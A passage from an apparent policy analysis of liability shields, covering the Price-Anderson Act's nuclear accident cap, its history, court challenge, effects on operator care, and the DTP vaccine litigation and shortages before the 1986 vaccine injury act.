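A recent dispute may reflect the difference between the two kinds of channeling. Japan agreed in 2026 to help pay for a $40 billion project to build small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama. According to nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026), a repost of a Financial Times report, the deal stalled because Japanese lenders feared that they might be liable for an accident. American officials assured them verbally that they would not be, but had put nothing in binding legal terms. The operator's cover would probably extend to a lender that a court found liable,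 but economic channeling doesn't stop people from suing the lender. The act protects companies that lease a plant to its operator, as long as they don't control the plant, but it has no similar clause for lenders.

The United States also belongs to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, which took effect in 2015 and lets the country keep economic channeling. Member countries contribute to a shared fund after a large accident. The NRC estimates that the fund would add about $57 million after an American accident, which is small compared with a $33.7 billion shortfall. The treaty matters more to American suppliers working abroad because it makes liability rules there more predictable. In return, American law requires the suppliers to pay the country's contribution to the fund, under a formula that the Department of Energy was still writing in early 2025.

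### How reactor owners replaced the government

In 1957 the government charged $30 a year for its indemnity for each thousand kilowatts of a reactor's heat output. For the 500-megawatt reactor in WASH-740, that came to $15,000 a year for $500 million of cover. The fee would cover the expected cost only if the yearly chance of an accident that used up the whole indemnity was below about 1 in 33,000, and nobody in 1957 knew whether it was.

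When Congress renewed the act in 1965, it reduced the government's indemnity by one dollar for every dollar of private insurance above $60 million. This saved the government money, but the total available to victims stayed at $560 million until the early 1980s. By then, consumer prices had more than tripled.

The larger change came in 1975, when Congress introduced retrospective premiums, initially set at between $2 million and $5 million per reactor. Congress meant them to phase out the government indemnity as the number of reactors grew. With $160 million of private insurance, for example, 80 reactors at $5 million each bring the total to $560 million without any government money. The industry reached that point in 1982, and from then on each new reactor or increase in insurance raised the cap.

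| Year | Main change | Total for one accident at a large plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Private insurance plus government indemnity | $560 million |
| 1966 | Companies waive defenses after the worst accidents | $560 million |
| 1975 | Retrospective premiums of up to $5 million per reactor | $560 million at first |
| 1988 | Maximum premium rises to $63 million | About $7.3 billion |
| 2005 | Maximum premium rises to $95.8 million | About $10.7 billion |
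| 2024 | Renewal to the end of 2065 | About $16.3 billion (2025 figures) |

The 1988 amendments raised the cap by far the most. Brown puts it at about $715 million just before them, so the increase was roughly tenfold. The 2005 figure comes from the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 109-99*, which counted 103 reactors in the pool. The cap has grown since then even though the pool has shrunk, because the NRC must adjust the premium for inflation at least every five years. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2018) reported that the premium rose from $121.3 million to $131.1 million in 2018, and the next adjustment, in 2023, raised it to today's $158 million.

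Congress has also let the act lapse twice, for about six months in 2002 and 2003 and for another nineteen months before the 2005 renewal. During these lapses, the NRC could not offer the act's protection to new plants. Existing plants kept their protection, as with the earlier expiry dates.

Congress last renewed the act in a government spending law in March 2024, not in the better-known ADVANCE Act, a nuclear law of the same year. The renewal extended the act from the end of 2025 to December 31, 2065, the longest extension so far. The next reports to Congress on whether to keep the act are due by the end of 2061. As of July 2026, the U.S. Code still listed the 2005 premium, without inflation adjustments.

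The old mix of private insurance and government indemnity still applies to reactors that produce less than 100 megawatts of electricity. Their owners don't pay retrospective premiums and need no more than $74 million of insurance under current NRC rules. The government covers damage above the required insurance, up to the original total of $560 million. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a plant designed by NuScale, with six 77-megawatt reactors in one pool of water. Together they would produce 462 megawatts, more than twice the planned output of the Dresden station, under the cap Congress chose in 1957. A small reactor holds less radioactive material, so a lower cap may be reasonable, but nobody based the $560 million on the harm such a plant could do.

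### The Supreme Court upholds the cap

The constitutional challenge of the 1970s came from the Carolina Environmental Study Group, along with a labor union and several dozen people who lived near two plants that the utility Duke Power was building in North and South Carolina. In 1977 a federal district judge ruled for them, finding that the cap bore no rational relation to the harm an accident could do, that it encouraged carelessness, and that it gave victims nothing in exchange for the rights they lost.

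No accident had happened, so the plaintiffs had to show that the cap was already hurting them. They argued that Duke would not finish the plants without it, and that the plants would warm nearby lakes and release small amounts of radiation. So the cap's opponents had to argue that the industry's threat to leave was real. The cap's defenders replied that without the act the government would have built reactors itself, and the neighbors would have faced the same effects. In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the Supreme Court dismissed that reply as speculation and accepted the district judge's finding that the plants would probably not be completed without the act. That finding covered only two plants in the 1970s, so it is poor evidence of what the whole industry would have done in 1957.

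The Court then upheld the cap. It treated the act as ordinary economic regulation, which needs only a rational purpose, and encouraging private nuclear power was one. Chief Justice Burger wrote for the Court that any figure would be partly arbitrary, and he gave weight to Congress's 1975 commitment to act if damage exceeded the cap. In response to the concern that the cap would encourage carelessness, the Court noted that it did not loosen licensing and that an operator would lose its own plant in a serious accident.

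The Court also held that victims got a guaranteed fund and a waiver of defenses in return, and that these were a "reasonably just substitute" for an ordinary lawsuit, which might end in a judgment against a bankrupt utility. The comparison is persuasive for accidents that the fund can cover. For damage above the cap, compensation depends on Congress voting the money.

### What Three Mile Island cost the insurers

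Less than a year after the ruling, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island. The insurance pools had $140 million available for the site. The NRC reports that insurers were ready to help by the time Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. Their adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families and asked them to return any unspent money. Families sent back several thousand dollars. The pools also replaced lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families, and later settled a class action over economic losses.

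The last lawsuit ended in 2003, after the pools had spent about $71 million, including litigation costs. That total was half of the first layer, and no American accident has reached the second.

The NRC decided in 1980 that Three Mile Island was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, so the companies kept their legal defenses. According to Brown, no one has made such a decision about any other accident. Three Mile Island showed that the insurers could pay modest claims quickly, but the retrospective premiums, the no-fault rule and Congress's commitment remain untried.

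### Contractors at government sites

Companies and universities run most of the nuclear sites that belong to the Department of Energy (DOE), including its weapons laboratories. A separate part of the act requires DOE to indemnify these contractors, their suppliers and anyone else who is liable for an accident there. DOE covers up to $16.6 billion per accident in the United States, and the 2024 renewal raised the limit for accidents abroad from $500 million to $2 billion. DOE hasn't required contractors to buy their own insurance, so taxpayers pay for all damages up to these limits.

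They have paid far more than the commercial insurers paid for Three Mile Island. Brown reports settlements of about $78 million over Fernald, a uranium plant in Ohio, and more than $300 million over Rocky Flats, a plutonium plant in Colorado.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, DOE wanted American companies to improve the safety of Soviet-designed power reactors. The Price-Anderson Act covers accidents abroad only if the United States owns the nuclear material, and DOE would not offer a different indemnity. Brown writes that a number of contractors declined the work as a result.

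The indemnity covers gross negligence and willful misconduct. Congress considered excluding them in 1957 and again in the 1980s, but did not. By 1985 critics were attacking DOE and its contractors over safety and environmental problems at aging plants, and some wanted to let DOE recover its payments from the contractor responsible. The Senate offered penalties as a compromise, and Congress adopted them in 1988.

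Under the U.S. Code, anyone who signs a DOE indemnity agreement can face a civil penalty of up to $100,000 for each violation of the department's nuclear safety rules, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. The same penalties apply to subcontractors and suppliers. Employees and directors who knowingly and willfully break the rules can also face criminal charges. The trade is much clearer here than in the 1957 act, because accepting the indemnity exposes the contractor to the penalties.

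The terms were still generous to contractors. A contractor that breaks the rules pays a fine but keeps its indemnity, unlike a firm that breaks the conditions of a safe harbor, which loses its protection. At the maximum daily fine, DOE would have to prove 3,000 days of violations to recover a $300 million settlement. DOE did not publish its procedures for imposing the fines until 1993.

Congress exempted some of the most important contractors from penalties, including the University of California at Los Alamos and AT&T at Sandia, another weapons laboratory. In 2005 it replaced those exemptions, for new contracts only, with a rule that a nonprofit contractor's penalties in a year can't exceed the fees it earns under the contract that year. During the same renewal, a House committee proposed letting the government recover its payments from contractors guilty of intentional misconduct, but Congress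 left that out of the final law.

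## Did the liability cap make nuclear operators less careful?

The owner of a failed reactor would pay only a small fraction of the damage from a catastrophe. Critics of the Price-Anderson Act argue that a company with so little at stake will spend too little on preventing one. Defenders answer that the plant, the regulator, the insurers and the rest of the industry all give the owner reasons to be careful. The defenders are mostly right about precautions that protect the reactor, but their case is weaker for precautions that protect only the people outside it.

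### The critics' case

In *Capping Environmental Liability*, Heyes and Liston-Heyes (2000) argue that a cap encourages companies to build too many plants and run them with too little care. They add that once the damage from an accident exceeds the cap, the owner has less reason to keep it from getting worse.

*How the Price-Anderson Act Failed the Nuclear Industry*, a 1990 student note in a Columbia University law journal, adds that the cap encourages companies to build near cities. A plant near a city can do far more harm, but the most that companies can owe stays the same. More than seven million people lived within 50 miles of the Zion plant outside Chicago. After an accident there, more victims would share the same fund than after one at a remote plant.

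The evidence about location is weak, because utilities have always had a reason to build near their customers. To show that the cap mattered, someone would have to know where utilities would have built the plants without it.

The note relies on economic models from a 1982 book by W. Wood. In these models, a firm with limited liability accepts a higher chance of an accident and chooses a location where an accident would do more damage. But regulators can prevent both effects if they consistently require every safety measure that is worth its cost. The critics' case therefore depends on both the cap and how well regulators do their job.

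### What the cap is worth to an owner

A cap that saves owners very little probably doesn't change their behavior much, so economists have tried to estimate the saving. They call it an implicit subsidy, because the government gives it without paying out money.

Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, started with what private insurers charged for the first $160 million of cover. A premium minus the insurer's overhead and profit is roughly what the insurer expects to pay out in an average year. They fitted a curve to this amount and the NRC's estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident. The curve gave the probability of an accident of any size, and they used it to calculate the average yearly damage above the cap.

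Heyes and Liston-Heyes published a correction in 1998. Dubin and Rothwell had assumed that the insurers paid only for accidents whose total damage was below $160 million. In fact, the insurers paid the first $160 million of any accident, however large. If *q* is the damage in millions of dollars, the corrected curve has to satisfy two conditions:

- The average yearly value of min(*q*, 160), which is what the insurers pay, is 0.28, or $280,000.
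- The yearly probability that *q* is at least 10,000, or $10 billion, is 0.0000008.

Part of the premium covered the first portion of losses from very large accidents, so Dubin and Rothwell had inferred too much risk from it. Correcting this reduced their estimates by a factor of four to ten.

The Congressional Budget Office's *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008) started from engineering studies instead of insurance premiums. It took the probability of fatal accidents from an NRC study of the Surry plant in Virginia, and it used a government model of a radiation release near Philadelphia for injuries and property damage. It counted $5 million for each death and $2.5 million for each injury.

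| Estimate | Starting point | Cap at the time | Subsidy per reactor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | Insurance premiums | $560 million | $60 million |
| Dubin and Rothwell | Insurance premiums | $7 billion | $21 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | Premiums, with the policy read correctly | $560 million | $13.3 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | Premiums, with the policy read correctly | $7 billion | $2.3 million |
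| Congressional Budget Office | Engineering studies | $10 billion | $0.6 million |

The highest figure is a hundred times the lowest. Part of the gap is real, because a higher cap leaves less damage uncovered, and part comes from the misread policy. The rest comes from guesses about very large accidents. At the NRC's probability, a $10 billion accident adds only $8,000 a year to the expected damage, so nearly all of the $2.3 million comes from the shape of the fitted curve. There have been too few large accidents to check that shape.

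The Congressional Budget Office's figure of $600,000 has a similar weakness. The one accident it describes would do $500 billion of damage and happen three times in 100 million years, which averages $15,000 a year. The office doesn't explain how it got from $15,000 to $600,000, and it warned readers not to treat the result as precise. It also left out accidents that kill nobody, because the industry's $10 billion of cover might already pay for them. But evacuations and contaminated land can cost more than that without any deaths from radiation.

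Heyes and Liston-Heyes also applied the premium method to a Canadian reactor under ten sets of assumptions. The estimated subsidy ranged from about C$0.7 million to C$208 million a year, depending mostly on the assumed damage from the worst accident. Raising that damage tenfold raised the subsidy at least tenfold, and experts' estimates of the damage ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion.

Heyes later disowned the numbers. Writing in *Regulation* (2002), a policy magazine, he called both academic estimates "at best, unreliable." The method assumes that somebody at the insurance company knows the true odds of a catastrophe and sets the premium to match, and he pointed out that no such person exists. He accepted that the true figure could be ten times his own. (In the same article he guessed at 0.5¢ to 30¢ per kilowatt-hour, which is hard to square with his earlier work. Spread over a large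 reactor's output, $2.3 million a year is about 0.03¢.)

Even a perfect estimate of the subsidy wouldn't measure the cap's effect on care. These studies compare an owner whose liability is capped with one insured for all the harm it could cause. *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, objects that without the act a company's liability would end at bankruptcy. The cap therefore reduces the incentive to be careful by less than the subsidy figures suggest.

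The 1988 amendments cut the subsidy by more than 80% on the corrected figures. But most of the added compensation would come from other companies, so the amendments helped victims much more than they strengthened each owner's incentive to be careful at its own plant.

### What the owner still loses

The Price-Anderson Act doesn't pay for a wrecked plant. The Congressional Budget Office assumed that a new reactor would cost about $2.4 million per megawatt to build, in 2006 dollars, so a large 1,000-megawatt reactor would cost about $2.4 billion.

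Suppose such a reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that destroys it, and one in ten of those accidents also does enormous damage outside the plant. Suppose also that the owner has another $10 billion in assets. The owner's expected loss from losing the plant is $240,000 a year. Without a cap, claims from the public would add as much as $100,000 a year to that expected loss. With the cap, which limits the owner's share of claims to about $166 million, they add about $1,700.

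With these invented but not unrealistic numbers, the owner keeps about 70% of its incentive to prevent a meltdown, but almost none of its incentive to keep a meltdown from harming the public, because by then it has already lost the plant. A stronger containment building (the thick shell around a reactor), a better evacuation plan or a more remote location would save the owner at most about $1,700 a year.

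At Three Mile Island, the core melted but the containment held, so the owner lost its reactor and the public's claims were modest. If the containment had failed, the neighbors could have lost far more, but the owner's loss of the reactor would have been no larger.

Insurance also reduces an owner's financial loss if its plant is destroyed. According to the credit-rating agency AM Best, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) writes essentially all the property insurance for American nuclear utilities. NEIL is a mutual, owned by the utilities it insures, and AM Best reports that it can charge each member up to ten times its annual premium after heavy losses. A careless owner may therefore pass much of the cost of losing its plant on to other utilities, which gives them a reason to watch it.

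### Regulators and insurers

If owners have little reason to pay for precautions that protect only the public, the NRC has to require them. It can do this through license conditions, and it can order a reactor to shut down. In 1979 it shut down five reactors after finding that important components might not withstand a local earthquake. A shutdown order is a more immediate threat to an owner than a lawsuit because it can come without an accident and stops the plant's income at once.

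The NRC's record is mixed, though. The student note reports that in 1979 the agency itself listed 17 unresolved safety issues that affected several plants, and that both major investigations of Three Mile Island criticized the agency. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, a report by the watchdog group POGO, accused the NRC of letting serious problems fester for nearly twenty years.

Even a strict regulator leaves some decisions to the company. In the 1990s the city of Toronto and others challenged Canada's nuclear liability cap in court, and Ralph Winter, a Toronto professor, testified for them. According to *Regulation*, he cited an internal memo from the utility Ontario Hydro. In his view, the memo showed that the company had discretion over safety despite regulation and looked for cheaper alternatives to safety spending.

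Private insurers also have their own specialist engineers inspect plants regularly, according to Trout's 2024 paper. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that covers damage to the public, sends its findings and recommendations to the plants. It has no competitor in that business, so a demanding inspection won't drive a customer to a rival.

Premiums probably have little effect on how careful operators are. Even a 20% discount for good behavior would save the average one-reactor site only about $220,000 a year. Insurers' power to refuse cover matters more, since a plant can't keep its license without insurance.

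Insurance can also make an owner less careful. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect, which is most likely for catastrophes. Nuclear insurers have good reason to prevent losses, but the liability pool pays at most $500 million per site. The pool has no more financial reason than the owner to limit damage beyond that amount.

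### The industry polices itself

After the Three Mile Island accident, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that evaluates plants against standards that often exceed the legal minimum. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), every company responsible for running or building a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to INPO since it was founded.

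INPO's teams visit each plant and give it an overall numerical score. The teams include staff from other utilities, which lent more than 600 people for short assignments in 2006. If a company ignores the findings, INPO's chief executive can take the matter to the company's chief executive and then to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership, though it had never done so by 2007. Suspension would make it harder for the company to get insurance, because NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO. NEIL can also read its members' INPO evaluations.

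In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees draws on more than a hundred interviews to describe appalling safety practices before Three Mile Island. He considers INPO a major cause of the change that followed. Trout cites a case from the book in which a utility ignored INPO's warnings. INPO took the unusual step of sharing them with the company's board and the NRC, and the company's two top executives lost their jobs.

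Retrospective premiums strengthen the companies' interest in one another's safety. A company with 20 reactors could owe $3.3 billion for an accident at another company's plant. But the premiums can't be the main reason INPO exists, because they were still at most $5 million per reactor when the industry founded it. INPO says utilities founded it because they realized that any one company's conduct affected them all.

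The premiums give an owner much less reason to take care at its own plant, because they are no higher for a badly run reactor than for a well-run one.

INPO keeps its evaluations confidential, and its members avoid using its documents in lawsuits. Secrecy probably makes plant staff more candid, but the public can't check the scores. INPO has also missed or failed to fix serious problems. In 2002, after the industry had policed itself for more than twenty years, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio turned out to have a badly degraded reactor vessel lid. INPO's own report on the event found failings in the plant's safety culture.

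### Suppliers have less to lose

Reitze and Rowe point out that a utility has a massive investment in its plant to protect, but the companies that build the plant may not. Because the operator's coverage extends to suppliers, a company whose design flaw caused a disaster might not have to pay the plant's neighbors any of its own money.

This is arguably a bigger problem than the cap on operators. The threat of a lawsuit works best on a company that knows about the danger and has enough money to pay damages. In 1957 General Electric and Westinghouse met both conditions better than most utilities did.

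Suppliers still face other pressures to be careful. The act doesn't protect a supplier if the owner sues over a ruined plant, although their contract can specify who bears that risk. Utilities are expert buyers who can insist on a safe design, and the NRC has to approve it. But a utility's money is mostly in the reactor, so it has a strong reason to demand reliable pumps and much less reason to pay extra for a stronger containment.

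INPO covers suppliers only through a voluntary program, which had 18 members in 2007. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's Jeff Place said that a fair number of the industry's new entrants had joined and that INPO was still talking to the others. This gap in coverage matters because a company with a new design probably knows more about the design's flaws than its customers or the regulator do.

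### The safety record

By INPO's figures, American plants have improved a great deal. In the early 1980s, a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have, and its safety systems automatically shut the reactor down six times a year. By 2007, the median was above 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Workers' radiation doses and the rate of industrial accidents had each fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

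The industry reported these numbers itself, but an improvement this large would be hard to invent. The cap was in force the whole time, so it didn't prevent plants from becoming much safer to work in and more reliable.

However, owners pay for most of these problems with or without the cap, since shutdowns and worker injuries cost them money. Fewer sudden shutdowns probably also mean fewer chances for an accident to begin, but the figures don't measure how well a plant would protect its neighbors after a meltdown, where the cap should do the most harm.

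The Department of Energy's contractors also had a liability shield, but unlike commercial operators, they had no plant of their own to lose and no insurer to satisfy. The settlements over Fernald and Rocky Flats were far larger than the payments after Three Mile Island. Weapons work was secret and often urgent, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the shield, but it suggests that the risk of losing a plant and the need to satisfy an insurer matter a good deal for commercial owners.

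### Countries without a cap

Finland, Germany, Japan and Switzerland set no limit on an operator's liability. (Heyes and Liston-Heyes say that every country with nuclear power has a cap, and they include Japan. They may have been thinking of the insurance that Japan requires, which does have a limit.)

The owner of the Fukushima plant, Tokyo Electric Power Company, had unlimited liability, but this didn't prevent the accident when a tsunami struck in 2011. According to Earth Track, a critic of energy subsidies, even the lowest official estimate of Japan's liabilities is more than 15 times the most the American pool could pay. No utility could cover that, so in practice the company's limit was its own assets plus whatever help it expected from the government.

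Fukushima shows that unlimited liability is not enough to make an operator careful. Liability may still have had some effect, since the company might have taken even less care under a cap. The comparison also can't show how liability affects suppliers, because Japan's law protects them from it too.

A broader comparison would not show whether the cap made operators less careful, because the four countries have different regulators, reactor designs and natural hazards, and far fewer reactors than the United States. The United States has no comparison group of its own either, because Congress passed the cap before any large private reactor started up.

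Severe accidents are also too rare to show whether the cap made operators less careful. If the cap doubled the yearly chance of a large release from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50,000 per reactor, the country's 95 reactors would have one about every 500 years on average instead of every 1,000. Several decades without such a release would be likely in either case.

The cap has probably led to some underspending on protection for the public, mainly on measures the NRC didn't require, and more among suppliers than operators. The size of the effect is unknown. According to *Regulation*, when Winter testified against the Canadian cap, he was confident that it raised the risk of an accident, but he couldn't say whether the increase was 13% or 35%, and he didn't believe anyone could.

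## Why did vaccine makers leave the market before 1986, and would the rest have followed?

In 1984, Wyeth Laboratories and Connaught Laboratories stopped distributing whooping cough vaccine in the United States, citing lawsuits and the cost of insuring against them. That left only one company selling a vaccine that almost every American child received. Nuclear firms had only threatened to withdraw in 1956, whereas these two companies did. Connaught returned to the market without any help from Congress, before Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act in 1986.

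### How courts widened the makers' liability

Some vaccines hurt a few people even when made correctly. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, made an exception for such products. Under this exception, a drug that nobody knew how to make completely safe was not defective if the maker prepared it properly and gave a proper warning. For prescription drugs, warning the doctor was normally enough.

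The exception began to shrink with the oral polio vaccine, which contains a live, weakened virus and in rare cases causes polio. In 1968 a federal appeals court ruled against Wyeth in the case of a 39-year-old man who developed polio after a mass vaccination campaign. A Wyeth salesman had helped set up the campaign, and no doctor had weighed the risk for each patient. The court held that Wyeth should have made sure the warning reached the people taking the vaccine.

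In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), an appeals court went further and ruled that Wyeth had to warn vaccine recipients itself or make sure the state did. A young girl had developed polio after receiving Wyeth's vaccine at a county clinic in Mission, Texas. Wyeth had no part in running the clinic and had shipped the vaccine to the state health department with a leaflet describing the risk. Its experts testified that the girl had probably caught a natural strain, but the jury found that the vaccine had caused her polio. The appeals court also presumed that her mother would have acted on a warning, although polio was spreading in the area and the alternative, a killed-virus vaccine, was hard to find.

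Judge Wisdom wrote that there was a strong argument for treating such injuries as "a foreseeable cost of doing business" that makers could pass on in their prices. In 1977 the same court upheld a verdict for a mother who had apparently caught polio from her vaccinated child, even though the family's pediatrician had given the vaccine.

The National Research Council's *Vaccine Supply and Innovation* (1985) says a skeptical lawyer could read these cases as making manufacturers pay for every injury a vaccine caused. Most courts had not gone that far. Oklahoma's supreme court declined to follow *Reyes*, and the manufacturer Lederle Laboratories won at least two later polio cases. But a company that sold the same vaccine in every state couldn't predict which rule the next court would apply.

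### The swine flu campaign

In early 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a flu that resembled the strain behind the 1918 pandemic. President Ford backed a plan to vaccinate the whole country before winter. Its planners assumed that drug companies would gladly make the vaccine for a fee close to cost, and didn't realize how much *Reyes* worried the companies and their insurers. *DTP Vaccine Related Injury* (Murray 1987) reports that insurers cancelled or sharply limited the companies' coverage. The vaccination bill then stalled because Congress didn't understand why the insurers were hesitating.

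The manufacturers refused to carry the risk themselves, largely because there was so little time for safety tests. Their refusal was credible because a company would lose little by turning down a single order priced close to cost, while an unexpected side effect among tens of millions of people could ruin it.

Congress gave in that August and passed a law under which people hurt by the swine flu vaccine could sue only the federal government. The government could then recover its costs from a manufacturer that had been negligent or had broken its contract.

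More than 45 million people got the swine flu vaccine before the government stopped the campaign in December 1976. The pandemic never came. About 1 in 100,000 recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. About 4,000 people filed claims, and by the end of 1983 the government had paid more than $73 million.

The National Research Council committee pointed out that this came to less than $2 per person vaccinated, which a modest price increase could have covered. But nobody knew the figure in the summer of 1976. Judges also decided all the swine flu cases, whereas a private company would often have faced juries. The law covered only one vaccine in one campaign. In it, Congress promised a permanent approach to such claims, but it didn't return to the subject for years.

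### The whooping cough scare

Children in the 1980s received their whooping cough (pertussis) vaccine as part of DTP, a combined shot that also protects against diphtheria and tetanus. The pertussis part used whole bacterial cells, and it caused more fevers and sore arms than the vaccine that later replaced it. It could also cause seizures. In a study of more than 15,000 doses at the University of California, Los Angeles, nine children had convulsions and nine collapsed, or about 1 per 1,750 doses for each. (Murray gives 1 in 1,750 as a rate of deaths or permanent injuries, which is not what the study counted.)

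Parents feared permanent brain damage most from the DPT vaccine. A British study published in 1981 put the risk of severe neurological harm at about 1 in 310,000. In April 1982 NBC broadcast *DPT: Vaccine Roulette*, about children who had suffered after the shot. According to *Balancing Consumer and Industry Interests in Public Health* (Rutkow, Maggy and colleagues, 2007), a mother named Kathi Williams then called a local radio station to ask whether other parents were doing anything, and the station put her in touch with three who had called with similar stories. They founded Dissatisfied Parents Together, a name chosen to match the vaccine's initials.

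William Foege, director of the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), told senators the following month that the program portrayed the children's suffering well but left out the harm whooping cough does. Two CDC scientists later estimated that the vaccine prevented about 322,000 cases a year and cut annual deaths from 457 to 44.

Later research did not support the fear of brain damage. In 1988 courts in Britain and Ontario each found "insufficient evidence" that the vaccine could cause it, according to the blog Vaxopedia. According to a 2025 handout from North Dakota State University, further studies found no true association, and the supposed injuries turned out to be an unrelated infantile epilepsy. The vaccine did cause fevers and seizures, but they did not lead to lasting harm.

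If the vaccine didn't cause the brain damage, better manufacturing couldn't have prevented it, and the only sure way to avoid the suits was to stop selling. But a vaccine with fewer frightening side effects might have drawn fewer suits, so the lawsuits still gave manufacturers some reason to make the vaccine safer.

### Lawsuits and prices

| Year | New DTP suits | Price of a dose, before tax |
|---|---|---|
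| 1978 | 1 | |
| 1984 | 73 | $2.80 (market price) |
| 1986 | 255 | $11.40 (Lederle's highest price) |
| 1989 | 50 | |
| 1990 | Perhaps under 25 by late November | $5.41 (Lederle's list price) |

The 1978 and 1984 figures come from NDSU, except for the price, which is from a 1986 article by the CDC's Hinman that Vaxopedia quotes. The later figures come from Lederle president Ron Saldarini's November 1990 testimony to a federal advisory commission, as reported in the drug-industry newsletter Pink Sheet.

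The sums that parents demanded grew too. The average claim rose from $10 million in 1978 to $46.5 million in 1984. Hinman calculated that the 1984 suits asked for $1.3 billion in total, more than 20 times the value of that year's DTP sales. (At $46.5 million each, 28 suits would add up to $1.3 billion, so most of the 73 probably didn't name a sum.)

Plaintiffs rarely get what they ask for, and judging by past payments, vaccine makers' alarm about lawsuits looks exaggerated. When the National Research Council committee surveyed manufacturers in the spring of 1984, the four that answered had 166 vaccine suits pending, but over the previous decade they had paid only $2 million in settlements and about $1.8 million in legal costs.

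But the record was a poor guide to future liability costs. In April 1984 an Idaho jury awarded $1.1 million against Lederle over DTP, and in June a Kansas jury awarded $10 million over its polio vaccine, including $8 million in punitive damages. At $2.80 a dose, $10 million equaled the revenue from about 3.6 million doses of DTP. By 1985 some manufacturers were spending several million dollars a year on lawyers. Saldarini testified that Lederle had spent $48 million settling suits in the three years before November 1990. Manufacturers also had to plan for claims far in the future, because many states don't start the deadline for suing until a child grows up.

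In the Idaho case, *Toner v. Lederle*, the family brought a design-defect claim, arguing that Lederle could have sold a safer pertussis vaccine like the one Eli Lilly had marketed until 1975. However, a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) panel had questioned how well Lilly's vaccine worked, and Wyeth, which bought the rights, never got a license to sell it. *Vaccines and Product Liability*, a 1985 article in the magazine *Regulation*, argued that judges are bad at designing products because they see the injured person in court but not the people a design change would leave worse off. That criticism fits *Toner* well, since a less effective vaccine would have left more children with whooping cough.

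### The shortage of December 1984

Wyeth announced in June 1984 that it would stop distributing pertussis vaccine because of the cost of litigation. On December 12 Connaught said it was leaving too, "rather than pay sharply higher rates for liability insurance," as the *New York Times* put it. That left Lederle, which had just produced two batches that failed its own quality standards. On December 13 the CDC asked doctors to postpone booster shots for older children so there would be enough vaccine for infants.

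The shortage therefore happened because lawsuits and insurance costs had left only one supplier, which then had trouble at its factory. If there had been three suppliers, people outside the company might not have noticed two bad batches.

Connaught soon found new insurance and resumed production, and the CDC announced on April 25, 1985, that the shortage had eased. Some accounts, including NDSU's, say that only one company still made the vaccine at the end of 1985, but Rutkow and colleagues use reports from the time to show that Connaught had returned.

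### Would the rest have followed?

One reason to believe the threat that more vaccine makers would leave is that so few remained. According to the National Research Council, the country depended on Lederle for polio vaccine and most of its DTP, and on Merck for the vaccines against measles, mumps and rubella. Lederle was also having trouble renewing its liability insurance. Each time a firm left, the remaining firm became the likely target of more future lawsuits. A large drug company could also give up a small product like DTP, whose total sales in 1984 were below $65 million, to protect its other assets.

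However, companies had other reasons to leave. Drug firms had been giving up vaccines for two decades by 1985, so the trend began well before *Reyes*. The government's choice of the oral polio vaccine for its campaigns in the early 1960s led manufacturers to stop making the killed-virus kind, and nobody made that kind in the United States from 1968 to 1975.

Government buyers also kept prices low. A report that the Pink Sheet covered in 1985 said manufacturers spent too little on a better DTP vaccine because of lowest-bidder purchasing. Years later, a speaker quoted in a New York Academy of Sciences article similarly complained that the government's price barely covered costs and that companies made money only in the private market. A manufacturer with a thin margin has little to lose by leaving, so low prices made threats to leave over liability more credible. They also offer another explanation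 for those threats.

Vaccine makers kept leaving the market after 1986. Wyeth, which by then owned Lederle's vaccine business, gave up its own combined whooping cough vaccine in the early 2000s, although the act had protected it for more than a decade. Flu vaccine makers also became scarce. Relias Media's *Flu shortage caused by liability fears?* attributes this to unpredictable demand, stricter factory inspections and flat prices, and reports very few lawsuits. It relies partly on a search by the trial lawyers' association, which had an interest in finding few. The act at first covered only routine childhood vaccines, so the flu companies' departures aren't evidence of whether its liability shield worked, but they do show that firms will leave without a wave of lawsuits.

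The most important evidence against the threat to leave the market is that DTP makers could raise their prices. *Changing Rules in Tort Law and the Market for Childhood Vaccines* (Manning, 1994) measured how much of the DTP price came from liability by comparing it with the price of DT, a vaccine against diphtheria and tetanus only. Adding the pertussis component costs almost nothing, but that component attracted the lawsuits, so Manning treated changes in the gap between the two prices as the cost of liability. *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* (Philipson, Sun and Goldman, 2010) summarizes his result as showing that liability accounted for up to 90% of the price of DTP.

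That may be too high, because a company whose competitors have left can also charge more, and the method would count its extra profit as liability costs. Lederle's numbers provide a rough check. In March 1988 the Pink Sheet reported that the company had just halved its internal liability surcharge to $2.62 a dose, while a new federal tax added $4.56. Together these raised the price by about 25%, which implies a price of a little under $8 at the end of 1987, about two-thirds of it for liability. Prices then fell as the number of lawsuits fell, which also supports Manning's explanation.

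Liability clearly dominated the price of DTP, but not of every vaccine. The price of Merck's measles, mumps and rubella vaccine rose from $15.15 to $24.11 between 1986 and 1990, even as the legal climate improved, and a Merck lawyer said the company had never specifically added a liability premium.

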